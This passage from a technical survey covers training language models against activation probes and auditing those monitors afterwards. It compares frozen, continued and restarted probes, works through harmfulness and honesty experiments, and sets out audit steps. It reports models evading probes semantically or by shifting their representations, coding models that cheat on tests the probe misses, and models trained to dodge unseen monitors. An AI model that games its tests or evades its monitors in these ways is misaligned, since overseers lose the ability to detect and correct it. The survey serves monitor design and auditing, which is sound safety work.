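This was at least partly semantic evasion. Before the training, a structured style of reasoning was more common in correct answers, and the probe had apparently learned to recognise that style. In a second run, which started from a less capable model, every answer ended up in the style, so it no longer correlated with correctness. Representation evasion may also have contributed, because the students didn't keep the copy that the probe read permanently frozen but replaced it with the latest version of the model each round.

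The collapse didn't occur when Yeung and Ramaswamy multiplied the probe's score by the result of an exact check. Incorrect answers could then earn at most 0.1, whatever the probe's score. Accuracy was 2.8 points higher than with the exact check alone, but not significantly so in their more cautious analysis. The method needs an exact check, and a developer who has one may not need the probe. The study is a class project that used a very small model and two runs with the probe as the only reward, but it shows that a probe with high accuracy before training isn't necessarily a safe reward.

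### Does an easy honest solution explain the contrast?

Prasad and colleagues' explanation is that the honest behaviour was easier to learn than evasion. The three experiments also differ in other ways.

| | Coding with a deception probe | RLFR | Arithmetic with a probe as the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the probe | penalty | reward, multiplied by two ratings | whole reward |
| Activations come from | the current model | the original model | the latest saved version |
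| Another reward pays for the bad behaviour | yes | no | no |
| Honest option at the start | solves 20% of problems | can retract any claim | solves 57% or about 30% of problems |
| Result | most runs cheat | fewer false claims | accuracy collapses |

The frozen copy is the most obvious difference, but it probably doesn't explain why the coding runs failed. In those runs, cheating had become the main behaviour before the activations drifted. A frozen copy would have prevented the drift from earning any reward, but the model would still have found the cheats that the probe missed.

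The explanation based on how easy honest work is has better support. A model trained with RLFR can earn reward by retracting a claim, even if it doesn't know the correct fact. Prasad and colleagues expected retraction to be the easier skill and added a constraint to keep the model from relying on it too much. The coding model had no such option when it couldn't solve a problem. Results from medical chat also support this explanation. A correct diagnosis earned twice as much reward as agreeing with a mistaken patient, but training without a monitor still made the model more sycophantic because agreeing was easier to learn.

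Wong and colleagues' test with easier coding problems is the most direct evidence, because it changed little except the difficulty. The share of unmonitored runs that cheated fell from 100% to 60%, so an easier honest solution helps but isn't enough. The arithmetic experiment also suggests caution, because training on the probe's score made the model worse even though it could already solve more than half the puzzles. The less capable model, which solved about 30%, began to exploit the probe almost at once, while the better one took about 30 steps. That fits the explanation, but the probe was trained on the better model's answers and may simply have worked better on that model.

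Competing rewards probably matter as well. The biography experiment and RLFR were both meant to reduce invented facts. The reward in the biography experiment gave double weight to the number of facts, so an invented fact increased the reward whenever the probe missed it. In RLFR, no other part of the reward favoured false claims. The biography probe was also weaker, with an AUC of 0.68, compared with 0.94 for the probe that classified claims in RLFR.

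A better test would repeat RLFR with the same probes and frozen copy but without the option to retract. If the model then learned to write false corrections that the probes accepted, much of Goodfire's success would be explained by how easily the model could earn reward honestly. Repeating the coding experiment with a frozen copy would show how much the source of the activations matters.

In the meantime, a developer can measure how often the model solves each problem honestly before training starts. A cheat that the probe misses raises the reward most on problems the model never solves honestly, so removing or postponing those problems should reduce the pressure to evade the probe.

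## Deciding whether to update the probe during training

When a developer trains a model against a probe, they can keep the probe fixed or refit it as the model's activations change. Refitting prevents the easiest form of evasion, in which the model shifts all its activations across a fixed boundary. But it also keeps the model under pressure to evade the probe, and the model might then learn to represent the property in a form that no simple probe can read.

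### Three procedures

Each procedure begins with a set of labelled texts and a probe fitted to the original model's activations for them. Every training step then runs like this:

```
1. have the model write answers to a batch of prompts
2. score each token of those answers with the probe
3. change the model's weights to lower: probe loss + β × KL penalty
4. then, depending on the procedure:
     FROZEN      leave the probe alone
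     CONTINUED   run the labelled texts through the changed model;
                 train the current probe further on the new activations
     RESTARTED   run the labelled texts through the changed model;
                 discard the probe and fit a new one from scratch
```

The usual losses for a linear probe have no suboptimal local minima, so continuing to train the existing probe and restarting from scratch should lead to roughly the same probe if the fitting runs long enough. In practice, the two methods differ in how much computation they take and how far the probe lags behind the model.

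In the two-number model, subtracting 0.6w from all activations lowers every score by 3, so a frozen probe no longer flags anything. Refitting the probe restores the original scores by raising its constant b from −1 to 2. To evade a refitted probe, the model has to write something else or make its good and bad answers harder to tell apart.

Step 4 reuses the same labelled texts every time, so refitting corrects for changes in the activations but doesn't teach the probe about kinds of bad answer that nobody has labelled.

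### The harmfulness experiment

*Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, compares all three procedures. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* follows the same design and gives detailed figures. Both papers start from models that readily comply with harmful requests: Llama 3 8B Instruct, with its weights edited to suppress refusal, and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which came without a moderation mechanism.

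The probes were trained on 750 harmful and 750 benign answers from a public dataset, using activations at layer 19. The model was then trained for 50 steps, each with eight harmful and eight benign prompts. After every step, the continued linear probe was fitted for 2,000 more steps, while the restarted one was fitted from scratch for the original 5,000. The probe therefore stayed close to its best response to the model throughout training. The KL penalty covered only ordinary instructions, so it did not discourage the model from changing its answers to harmful requests.

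The researchers also tried a group of 16 probes that share a non-linear first layer. The group flags a token if any of its probes does. To compare the results, the researchers looked at the saved versions of each model that kept at least 95% of its original performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following, and chose the least harmful. They gave each chosen version 40 new harmful requests, and a language model scored the answers from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully harmful).

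| Probe during training | Mistral, linear probe | Mistral, 16 non-linear probes | Llama, linear probe | Llama, 16 non-linear probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Frozen | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Continued | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Restarted | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.22 |

With frozen probes, the probe loss fell to zero while the answers stayed largely harmful. The average scores of harmful and benign answers dropped together until both were on the safe side of the boundary. Lowering all the scores satisfies the loss because it also covers tokens in benign answers. Once the loss reached zero, the probe gave no further training signal.

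The harmful feature remained after training against a frozen linear probe. A fresh linear probe had an AUC of 0.88 on Mistral and 0.90 on Llama, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training. A developer could have replaced the evaded probe with a fresh one that worked, but the model would still have been harmful.

A frozen probe can also seem to work for a while. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) describes longer runs that used several kinds of monitor as loss terms. The best kept reward hacking low for about 300 steps. By step 720, none of the monitors flagged a set of hacking answers supplied to the model at its original threshold, even in runs where the model still rarely hacked. Since the text of those answers was fixed, the model's activations on them must have changed. The researchers proposed recalibrating or updating the monitors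 but did not test either.

### What the updated probes achieved

Training with the updated probes made the models much less useful for harm but did not teach them to refuse. Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of answers from the selected continued-probe models. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the Llama model explained that a "bomb" dish is one with exceptional flavour and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other answers claimed to provide a harmful program but contained placeholders or calls to functions that don't exist.

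A large share of the answers, especially from Mistral, broke down into repeated phrases or runs of numbers. Broken answers count as harmless, so part of the improvement in the table comes from models that stopped producing sensible text in response to harmful requests. The probe's loss penalizes certain activations but doesn't specify what a good answer would be. Performance on harmless requests declined less. The selected models refused at most 6% of 250 safe prompts, and their average performance on the three ability tests stayed at about 95% of the original or better, though the selection rule guaranteed this level of performance.

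The table doesn't show whether continuing or restarting the probe is better. When the researchers rescored the same saved models on the same 40 requests, the score rose from 0.22 to 0.35 for the Llama model trained with a continued linear probe, and from 0.22 to 0.38 for the one trained with 16 restarted probes. Differences of that size could therefore be noise. The frozen-probe models scored between 0.53 and 0.67 the second time, so it is more certain that they did worse.

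The two procedures did differ when the researchers applied the refusal-suppressing edit to the finished models. Harmfulness changed by −0.03 to +0.07 in the continued-probe models, but rose by 0.18 to 0.22 in three of the four restarted-probe models. The edit works by finding and removing the directions behind refusal, so resisting it is less impressive for models that hardly ever refused before it.

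Ordinary training was far more damaging. The researchers fine-tuned four of the updated-probe Llama models on 400 harmless conversations, and all four became harmful again. The harmfulness score of the model trained against 16 continued probes rose from 0.09 to 0.83. The original Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had conventional safety training, rose only from 0.11 to 0.12 after the same fine-tuning. Probe training may have added a small correction to a harmful model, which the new training then overrode, but the researchers did not test this explanation. Until someone finds a remedy, developers who use this method should assume that any later fine-tuning may undo it.

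The same researchers got cleaner behaviour when they trained for honesty. They trained Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, for 30 steps against continued probes on 16 layers, then pressured it to contradict beliefs it had stated elsewhere. The share of answers that didn't contradict those beliefs rose from 47% to 63% with linear probes, 70% with the non-linear group and 75% with a group of linear probes. The answers stayed coherent. When asked for an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, for example, the trained model objected that the claim was false. These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the best saved version using the same 100 prompts they used to report the result. They also didn't run a frozen probe for comparison.

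### Does updating make a model harder to probe?

Neel Nanda objected to regular updating in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, published in February 2026, before these results. If a developer retrains the probe often, say every 100 steps, Nanda expects training to favour models whose representations are hard to probe at all, which might break many interpretability tools at once. If the probe is frozen, he thinks the developer can probably fit another one afterwards. He presents both expectations as guesses that need testing, and concedes that updating would probably make the training more effective.

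A commenter replied by separating three outcomes:

- x: the model behaves as intended and doesn't shift its representations.
- y: it shifts them, but a refitted probe still works.
- z: it shifts them so that refitting no longer helps.

The commenter argued that anyone who trains against a probe already assumes z is unlikely, and that seeing y is no reason to drop that assumption. A model that has so far moved its representations in ways a linear probe can follow will probably keep doing so. Seeing y may therefore raise the probability of another shift, P(y or z | y), without raising P(z | y). The reply was that repeatedly refreshing the probe will eventually break it, because this puts much more optimisation pressure on "the property of being probeable".

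The reply is a fair objection to treating one observed shift as a warning. It doesn't answer the word "eventually". Suppose each refit carries the same small chance q of ending in z, independently of the others. After n refits, the chance that probing has failed is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q = 0.1%, the cumulative probability is about 5% after 50 refits and over 99% after 5,000. The commenter and Nanda could therefore both be right, since the commenter is talking about a single round and Nanda about a long training run. Real refits aren't independent, though. If the model can easily lower its score by behaving better, q may fall to almost zero once it has done so.

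How much pressure updating puts on probeability also depends on the details of the procedure. In step 3, the gradient treats the probe's current weights as fixed, so it doesn't reflect how the next refit will respond. Training therefore pushes the model away from the current probe without directly rewarding it for making later probes fail, although many such pushes could have that result. With a frozen probe, the pressure ends once the activations have crossed the boundary.

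The harmfulness experiment bears on both positions:

| Training | Fresh linear probe's AUC, Mistral | Fresh linear probe's AUC, Llama |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Frozen linear probe | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Continued linear probe | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Restarted linear probe | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 16 frozen non-linear probes | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| 16 continued non-linear probes | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| 16 restarted non-linear probes | 0.84 | 0.86 |

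Nanda was right that a developer can replace a frozen probe afterwards. But refitting the probe 50 times did almost no damage beyond what training against a frozen probe did. The small losses in the lower half of the table come from training against the non-linear group, whether or not it was updated. Some later layers did become harder to read when the probe was restarted at each step, which is the only sign in Nanda's favour. The table doesn't show this because it gives only the best layer for each model.

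The commenter also hoped that constant updating would make the model less likely to shift its representations, but the updated probes turned by up to about 90° from their original direction. The researchers attribute this to the model's changing representation. Some of the turning may come from how the probes are fitted, since Wehner and Fritz found that toxicity probes trained on separate samples from one unchanged model pointed in quite different directions.

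There are three reasons not to take the table as a general refutation of Nanda. Fifty steps is short, since the monitors in the reward-hacking runs above lasted for hundreds. The fresh probes in the table also classified texts from the dataset used to train the training probes, not the finished model's answers. And harmfulness may be an unusually robust feature. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable while Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports on 138 models fine-tuned on harmless data, with no probe in the training. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points, yet probes fitted before the fine-tuning could still separate harmful requests from harmless ones. If the feature survives that well with no probe in the training, its survival in the probe experiment is weaker evidence that updating is safe.

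Most importantly, nothing in the experiment rewarded harmful answers, so the model lost nothing if it lowered its probe score by writing about fajitas instead. By contrast, a toy network whose task required it to keep using a certain feature learned to hide that feature from a continually updated linear probe. A coding model that earns most of its reward by cheating might be closer to the toy network, particularly on problems it can't solve honestly. A long reinforcement learning run in which cheating is rewarded and the developer keeps refitting the probe would settle more of the disagreement. The test would have to include fresh non-linear probes, because a model can hide a property from linear probes while non-linear ones can still detect it.

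### Training a model to make its lies detectable

If training can make a property harder to read, it can presumably also make it easier to read. In the notation of the original game, the model and the probe would then both be trained to lower the probe's loss L(φ, θ), instead of the model changing θ to raise it.

*Inverting the Most Forbidden Technique*, a LessWrong post about a small project, tried this with Llama 3.1 8B. The "most forbidden technique" is a nickname for training against interpretability tools. The author first trained a linear probe on role-playing scenarios in which the model had a reason to lie, then fine-tuned the model on the same examples to minimize the probe's loss plus a KL penalty. In earlier attempts without the penalty, the model quickly lost the ability to write coherent text.

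The probe got better at detecting lies in role-playing scenarios that neither it nor the model had trained on. Before the fine-tuning, it had also generalised well to false statements about simple facts and reasonably well to a second set of scenarios with an incentive to lie, but the fine-tuning made it worse at both. It had never worked well on the hardest test, in which a model playing a trader conceals insider trading.

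The author suspected that the fine-tuning had too much freedom for such a small dataset. The fine-tuning used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights, and a setting called the rank determines how many. Halving the rank from 64 to 32 kept the gain on role-playing lies and recovered some, but never all, of the lost generalisation. Training the probe on the simple facts and then fine-tuning the model on the role-playing scenarios gave similar or slightly worse results.

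The model may have strengthened something that accompanies lies in the role-playing data but has little to do with lying, or it may have strengthened a real aspect of deception that is rare in the other datasets. The author put the odds at five to one in favour of the first explanation. Either way, the loss only rewards the model for separating the lies from the honest answers in the training set. The model can use any feature that differs between them, and the KL penalty doesn't restrict which one it uses.

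This result comes from one project on one model, and a larger and more varied set of lies might give a better one. It suggests that a developer who trains a model to be detectable should judge the result only on kinds of deception left out of the training, because AUC can rise on familiar lies while the probe misses unfamiliar ones.

### Choosing a procedure

A frozen probe suits methods that compute the score from a frozen copy of the original model, because that copy's activations don't drift and the probe doesn't need refitting. It can also suit a short run if the developer mainly wants to be able to fit a new probe later. If the probe reads activations from the model being trained, the developer should keep a fixed set of known bad texts and run them through the model every few steps. If the true positive rate at the original threshold falls, the activations are moving across the probe's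 boundary, even if the AUC is steady. The clearest sign of failure is a probe loss near zero while independent checks find as much bad behaviour as before.

For a loss term that acts on the current model's activations, the evidence favours a continued probe. With less than half the fitting steps, it did about as well as a restarted probe. It was also more robust to the refusal-suppressing edit and avoided the loss of readability in later layers. A developer should still occasionally fit a probe from scratch and compare the two. If the new probe does clearly better, the continued one has not kept up with the model and needs more fitting steps or a restart. Restarting at every step makes sense mainly when the continued probe repeatedly falls behind.

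Refitting takes extra work because the model has to process the labelled texts again each time. In the harmfulness experiment, that meant 1,500 texts for every 16 answers the model wrote. Participants in the discussion of Nanda's essay disagreed about how hard it would be to build this into a large developer's training systems. One expected it to be very annoying, while another thought adding a probe would take a few days and refitting it regularly wouldn't be much harder.

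With either kind of updating, the developer should record the AUC of both the refitted linear probe and a non-linear probe at every layer, using held-out labelled texts. If the linear probe's AUC declines while the non-linear probe's holds steady, the model is making the property harder for a linear probe to detect. If both decline but the bad behaviour doesn't, the developer should stop the run and go back to an earlier saved version. Both AUCs can hold steady while the model learns a new kind of bad answer, so people also need to label a sample of the model's latest answers and add them to the texts used for refitting.

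## Checking whether the monitor still works after training

When a model has finished training against a probe, a low rate of alarms can mean that the model has stopped behaving badly or that the probe has stopped noticing. An audit can usually tell the two apart if the developer works in this order:

1. Count the bad behaviour by a method that doesn't use a probe.
2. Run the original probe on the finished model at its original threshold.
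3. Run the same texts through the original and the finished model and compare the scores.
4. Apply held-out probes, which the developer fitted before training and never used in it.
5. Fit fresh probes to the finished model and test them on familiar and unfamiliar kinds of text.
6. Repeat the audit on models trained with other random seeds.

### Counting without the probe

For a coding model, the developer can run every answer against tests that the model can't overwrite. Most behaviour has no such test, so people have to label a random sample of answers, including ones the probe didn't flag.

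This step is needed even if you track the number of alarms, because that number can fall either when the probe misses more bad answers or when the model gives fewer of them. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is bad, and the probe has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. The table shows what happens in 100,000 answers if the probe's true positive rate falls to 60%, and if the model improves instead.

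| | Before | Probe gets worse | Model gets better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad answers | 100 | 100 | 63 |
| True positive rate | 95% | 60% | 95% |
| Bad answers flagged | 95 | 60 | 60 |
| Good answers flagged | 999 | 999 | 999 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 8.7% | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| Bad answers missed | 5 | 40 | 3 |

When the probe gets worse, the total number of alarms falls from 1,094 to 1,059. Nobody would notice this drop of 35, because two batches of this size differ by about 46 alarms (one standard deviation) by chance alone. Checking every alarm would show that the real ones had fallen from 95 to 60. But that check can't distinguish the last two columns, which differ only in the answers that the probe passed. Reviewers sampling those answers in the middle column would have to read about 2,500 to find one miss.

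The audit therefore needs a collection of confirmed bad cases, and the number of cases limits what the developer can conclude. By the calculation used earlier for 300 cases, a probe that misses none of 60 could still have a miss rate of about 5%, since a probe with that rate would catch all of them 4.6% of the time (0.95⁶⁰). A large drop in the catch rate takes fewer cases to detect. With 20 cases, a probe that catches 95% will catch at least 17 of them 98% of the time, while a probe that catches 60% will do so only 2% of the time.

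If one answer in 1,000 is bad, the developer has to check about 20,000 random answers to find even 20 bad ones. The developer can get them sooner by setting tasks that make cheating tempting, or by reusing bad answers saved from earlier runs, but these may not resemble the bad answers the finished model gives in ordinary use. Showing that the behaviour has gone also takes a large sample, because reviewers have to check about 3,000 answers and find no bad ones before they can conclude that the rate is below one in 1,000.

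### The original probe at its original threshold

As in the two-number model, shifting all the scores by the same amount leaves the AUC unchanged but can move many bad texts below the threshold. Suppose the scores of good texts follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scores of bad texts follow one with mean 3 and the same standard deviation. The AUC is 0.98, and a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of good texts and 75% of bad ones. If training lowers every score by 1, the AUC is still 0.98, but the same threshold flags only 37% of bad texts.

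Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found nearly the same numbers in a real model. They fitted linear probes on a public model to detect harmful prompts, then applied them unchanged to the model's successor. Between two versions of Mistral-7B-Instruct, the probe's true positive rate fell from 74% to 37%, while its AUC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. In another update, the scores rose instead, and the false positive rate went from 1% to 15% while AUC changed by only 0.006.

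Across 18 such comparisons, the false positive rate at least doubled in ten and at least halved in one. All 18 passed a check built from the AUC criteria that Duan (2026) had proposed in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*

AUC can also mislead before any update, as it did for the deceptive agent runs described earlier. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) reports a detector that had a high AUC on some families of jailbreaks but missed most of the jailbreaks in them at its chosen threshold. For some families, the true positive rate changed sharply over a narrow range of false positive rates. The audit should therefore report the true positive rate at the deployed threshold, separately for each kind of bad behaviour.

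If all the scores have shifted by the same amount, the developer only needs to reset the threshold. They run a stored set of good texts through the finished model and set the threshold at the score that 1% of them reach. In the bell-curve example, this moves the threshold from 2.33 to 1.33 and restores the 75% detection rate. Shire and Kim used this method to return the false positive rate to its target in all nine comparisons in the first phase of their study, without new labels.

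The stored texts must not include harmful ones, though. With 1,000 stored texts, the threshold is near the tenth-highest score, so ten harmful texts with very high scores can push it above nearly everything the probe should catch. In tests of this kind of contamination, the reset probe flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

Testing the probe on harmless texts also can't show whether it still catches harmful ones. In some models that Shire and Kim deliberately altered, detection fell for one category of harm, but neither the AUC nor the scores of harmless prompts showed the drop. They found it by testing the probe on 47 to 99 held-out, labelled harmful prompts per category.

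### The same text in two models

If the original probe now misses more bad texts, the developer can find out why by scoring two sets of confirmed bad texts, one saved before training and one written by the finished model. The developer runs each set through both the original and the finished model. The numbers below are invented, but they show the two patterns to look for.

| Bad texts | Activations from | TPR after semantic evasion | TPR after the activations change |
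|---|---|---|---|
| Saved before training | original model | 95% | 95% |
| Saved before training | finished model | 94% | 57% |
| Written by the finished model | original model | 60% | 93% |
| Written by the finished model | finished model | 58% | 55% |

Detection falls when the text changes in the first pattern and when the model changes in the second. The saved texts matter even if the finished model no longer writes any bad ones, because a probe can weaken during a training run in which the model doesn't cheat, as it did in one of the coding runs Wong and colleagues examined. The developer should also score good texts in both models. If their scores have shifted as much as those of the bad texts, resetting the threshold may be enough.

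Ordinary training also changes activations, so the second pattern doesn't prove that the model learned to evade the probe. Duan froze linear probes on two open models, then updated the models in routine ways with no monitor involved. The probe's AUC fell by at least 0.05 in about 43% of cases after LoRA fine-tuning, and in about 2% after quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory.

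The damage also depended on the property the probe detected. Probes for private information had a drop of this size in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for probes that detect requests a model should refuse. For harmfulness probes, the median loss was only 0.024 in AUC but 10 percentage points in true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) reports more extreme drift. Probes on small models fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of continued training, although the information was still in the activations. Dingeto restored the probes in all nine cases by multiplying the new activations by a matrix and adding a constant. Fitting this correction requires only unlabelled texts run through both versions of the model.

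In a separate test, Duan repaired every damaged probe with a similar method, but judged the repairs by AUC, which does not depend on a threshold. Shire and Kim tried two such corrections, and with one of them the false positive rate at the old threshold was far from its target every time. A developer who realigns the activations should therefore also reset the threshold.

To separate evasion from ordinary drift, the developer needs a control model trained on the same tasks, with the same seed and number of steps, but without the monitor in its reward. If scores on the saved texts fell by 0.30 with the monitor and by 0.05 without it, training against the monitor probably caused most of the fall. The comparison is imperfect because the control may learn to cheat and so develop differently in other ways.

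The direction in which scores change is another clue to whether a model is evading the monitor. Evasion lowers scores on bad texts, whereas the updates that Shire and Kim studied more often raised scores on good texts. But scores can also fall a long way for reasons other than evasion, as they did after the Mistral update.

The comparison should use the probe's scores rather than a broader measure of how much the activations have changed. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, applied probes from four base models to eight successors. The direction from the average activation on safe prompts to the average on unsafe prompts had turned by 17° to 35°. Yet the probes' AUC on the prompts Tsatsos used to build them changed by between −0.011 and +0.027, and the size of the turn didn't predict the change. Much of the movement was apparently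 in directions that don't affect the probes' scores.

### Held-out monitors and shared failures

If a held-out probe still works on the finished model, the evasion was probably specific to the probe used in training. If the held-out probe also fails, the evasion may be general, or the two probes may have shared weaknesses from the start. The developer can measure those shared weaknesses before training starts.

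Let p₁ and p₂ be the miss rates of two monitors and ρ the correlation between their misses. By a standard identity that Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, apply to pairs of AI overseers, the share of bad cases that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ √( p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂) )

If two monitors each miss 10% of bad cases and their misses are independent, both miss 1%. If the misses have a correlation of 0.28, both miss 3.5%. Training favours texts that the first monitor misses, so for a model under training, the held-out monitor's miss rate on those texts matters more. A held-out monitor that misses 10% of bad cases in an ordinary test should miss about 35% of the ones that get past the first monitor (3.5% out of 10%), even if training only selects among the texts in that test.

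The figure of 0.28 comes from Gorbett and colleagues, who had 15 open models, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, judge the same true and false claims. They read each model's judgement from both its text answer and a linear probe, then counted how often two models accepted the same false claim. Pairs of probes both accepted 9.1% of false claims, compared with 13.3% for pairs of text answers, but only because each probe was more accurate on its own. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as the text answers' errors (ρ = 0.25 for text).

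Choosing models from different families, the obvious way to get more independent monitors, helped surprisingly little. For one type of probe, it lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but the rate of shared errors only from 9.8% to 8.9%. For the other type, shared errors rose slightly. The formula explains why lowering the correlation helps so little. If two monitors each miss 10%, the same fall in correlation would lower the joint miss rate from 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving both miss rates to 5% while leaving the correlation at 0.36 would lower the joint miss rate to 2.0%.

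More accurate models can also make less independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike among accurate models and among models with the same developer or architecture. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (2026) found the same pattern among monitors. It also found that the average correlation within a group of monitors barely predicted how much combining them would help. In that study, selecting monitors for independent errors didn't beat using the single best one.

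Combining different kinds of monitor looks more promising, as Cunningham and colleagues showed with a probe and a text classifier. A developer should therefore hold out at least one good monitor of each kind.

All these correlations come from models that had not been trained against the monitors. Such training could make the correlations worse, and the text judges' shared loss of accuracy in the coding experiments is a sign that it does. The joint miss rate on the finished model's own bad answers is the reliable measure, if there are enough of those answers to estimate it.

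### What a fresh probe can show

A fresh probe can succeed where the deployed probe has failed, so its success doesn't show that the deployed probe still works. Fresh probes also have two other limits.

One difficulty is that the check needs labelled examples of the behaviour, which are scarce if training has made the behaviour rare. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* found that having many examples without the behaviour partly makes up for this. With only one to ten examples of the behaviour, training on hundreds or thousands without it raised AUC by about 0.05 compared with using equal numbers of each. The tasks were detecting spam and detecting lies that a prompt had pressured the model to tell, so detecting subtler deception may require more examples.

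If there are no new bad answers, the developer has to fit the probe on old ones, so the finished model is only reading text that something else wrote. The property may be easier to detect when the model reads a lie than when it writes one.

The other limit is that a fresh probe can learn surface cues in the test set. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* reports that, in another harmless "bomb" recipe like the one for fajitas, a fresh probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". The paper takes this as a sign that the harmful concept is still detectable, but a probe that had only learned to react to the word would also score it highest.

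Tsatsos has a good way to test whether probes detect more than wording, which is to train a second classifier that uses only the text. On prompts where safe and unsafe requests share alarming words, such as killing a Python process and killing a person, the probes had AUCs of 0.88 to 0.93 and the text classifier had 0.73. On prompts from other sources, the probes' AUCs fell to between 0.67 and 0.84, and the text classifier's fell to 0.64. Wording could therefore account for nearly all of the weakest probe's performance on the new prompts. A threshold that caught 90% of unsafe prompts in the first set caught only 19% to 34% in the second.

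The audit should therefore test fresh probes on kinds of text they weren't trained on, using a test that a probe could pass before the model was trained. In the honesty experiment in *Alignment via Training Against Probes*, fresh probes scored 0.98 or more on three of four datasets, both before and after training. On the fourth, MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict their own beliefs, a fresh probe had an AUC of 0.73 on the original model and 0.72 and 0.69 on two trained models. With 100 honest and 100 dishonest examples, the standard error is about 0.035, so these drops could easily be noise. The developer should first fit the same kind of probe to the original model, and look for a better test if that probe does poorly.

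A newly trained probe that works on the original model but fails on the finished one is an ambiguous warning. Sometimes the information is gone. One of the training objectives that Dingeto tried erased details from the activations, and newly trained probes couldn't recover them. In other cases a non-linear probe can still read the property, so the developer should try one before drawing any conclusion. *Neural Chameleons* showed that developers can train models to evade activation monitors that weren't used in training, including monitors fitted to the finished model afterwards.

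### Seeds and the overall result

The audit so far describes one trained model. To evaluate the training method, the developer has to repeat it with other seeds, and even ten runs without evasion are consistent with a failure rate as high as about 26%. Seeds that supplied the probe's training data shouldn't count, because evasion in the coding experiments appeared only on new seeds. For a very large model, the developer may be able to afford only one run. The audit then applies to that model alone, and repeated runs on smaller models can give only a rough idea of how reliable the method is.

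The table assumes that the developer has a control model trained without the monitor.

| Bad behaviour, counted without a probe | Original probe at its original threshold | Scores on identical texts | Fresh probe | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much rarer | catches saved bad texts | little changed | works | the behaviour has largely gone and the monitor still works |
| Much rarer | misses saved bad texts | lower | works | the behaviour has largely gone, but the monitor has weakened |
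| Still common | catches saved bad texts, misses new ones | little changed | works after training on new examples | semantic evasion |
| Still common | misses saved and new bad texts | much lower than in the control | works | representation evasion |
| Any level | misses more, or raises more false alarms | changed about as much as in the control | works | ordinary drift |
| Still common | misses saved and new bad texts | much lower than in the control | fails, but works on the original model | representation evasion that also defeats this type of probe |
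| None found in a small sample | too few bad cases to estimate a miss rate | changes no larger than the noise | weak even on the original model | the test is too weak to tell |

Real results will often mix these patterns, as the coding runs did. In the fourth row's case, if held-out probes on other layers still work, the developer can probably switch to one of them, at least until the next round of training.

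If the audit shows ordinary drift or a weakened monitor, the developer usually needs to set a new threshold or refit the probe. If it shows semantic evasion, the developer needs labelled examples of the new behaviour. If it ends in the last row, the developer needs more confirmed bad cases before relying on the monitor.

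## What to expect when a deployed model has been under pressure from its monitor

A full audit needs saved versions of the model, a control run and a stock of confirmed bad cases. Someone judging a deployed model without these can still ask how the monitor's output affected the model's development. A developer who never used the monitor's score in a reward may still have used it to choose training data, pick between finished models or decide what to repair. Each of these uses makes it more likely that a model the monitor fails to catch will reach users.

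### Four routes, from strongest to weakest

The routes differ most in how many decisions depend on the monitor's score. The numbers below are rough, except the one for the coding runs.

| Route | Decisions that depend on the score | How evasion can result |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the score | at least one per answer (102,400 in a 400-step coding run by Wong and colleagues) | training reinforces whatever lowers the score |
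| Labelling or filtering data | one per example, usually before training | training reinforces the bad examples that the monitor missed |
| Choosing among checkpoints (saved versions of a model) or recipes (choices of data and settings) | perhaps a few dozen | a version that evades the monitor by luck looks best |
| Fixing what the monitor flags | a handful per model | the developer stops work when the alarms stop |

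Suppose one training run in 10,000 happens to produce a model that cheats in a way the monitor misses. If a developer chooses among 20 models, there is at most a 0.2% chance that any of them is such a model. If one answer in 10,000 during a reinforcement learning run were a missed cheat, the run would contain ten or more of them, as calculated earlier.

Selection also has a limited effect on activations. If models' average probe scores on a fixed set of bad texts follow a bell curve, the lowest score among 20 models will typically be 1.9 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest among 1,000 will be only 3.2 below. Training, by contrast, can keep lowering the score at every step.

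A developer who filters new answers after every batch, as Wong and colleagues did in some runs, makes far more filtering decisions than one who filters a dataset once. Developers can also remove whole data sources instead of individual examples. Goodfire's web page *Large Language Models* reports that removing sources identified with probes reduced a harmful behaviour by 84%, compared with 63% for removing individual examples. Removing a source also removes bad examples that the probe would have missed when checking them individually.

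### Selecting models that pass a check

Suppose half of the models a developer could train are good, and a check passes 90% of good models and 10% of bad ones. Out of 1,000 models, 450 good ones and 50 bad ones pass. If the developer throws away each model that fails and trains another independently, the first to pass has a 90% chance of being good.

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (MacDermott, 2025) uses the same check but assumes only 10% of models are good. Out of 1,000 models, 90 good ones and 90 bad ones then pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being good. If only 1% of models were good and they passed only twice as often as bad ones, that chance would be about 2%.

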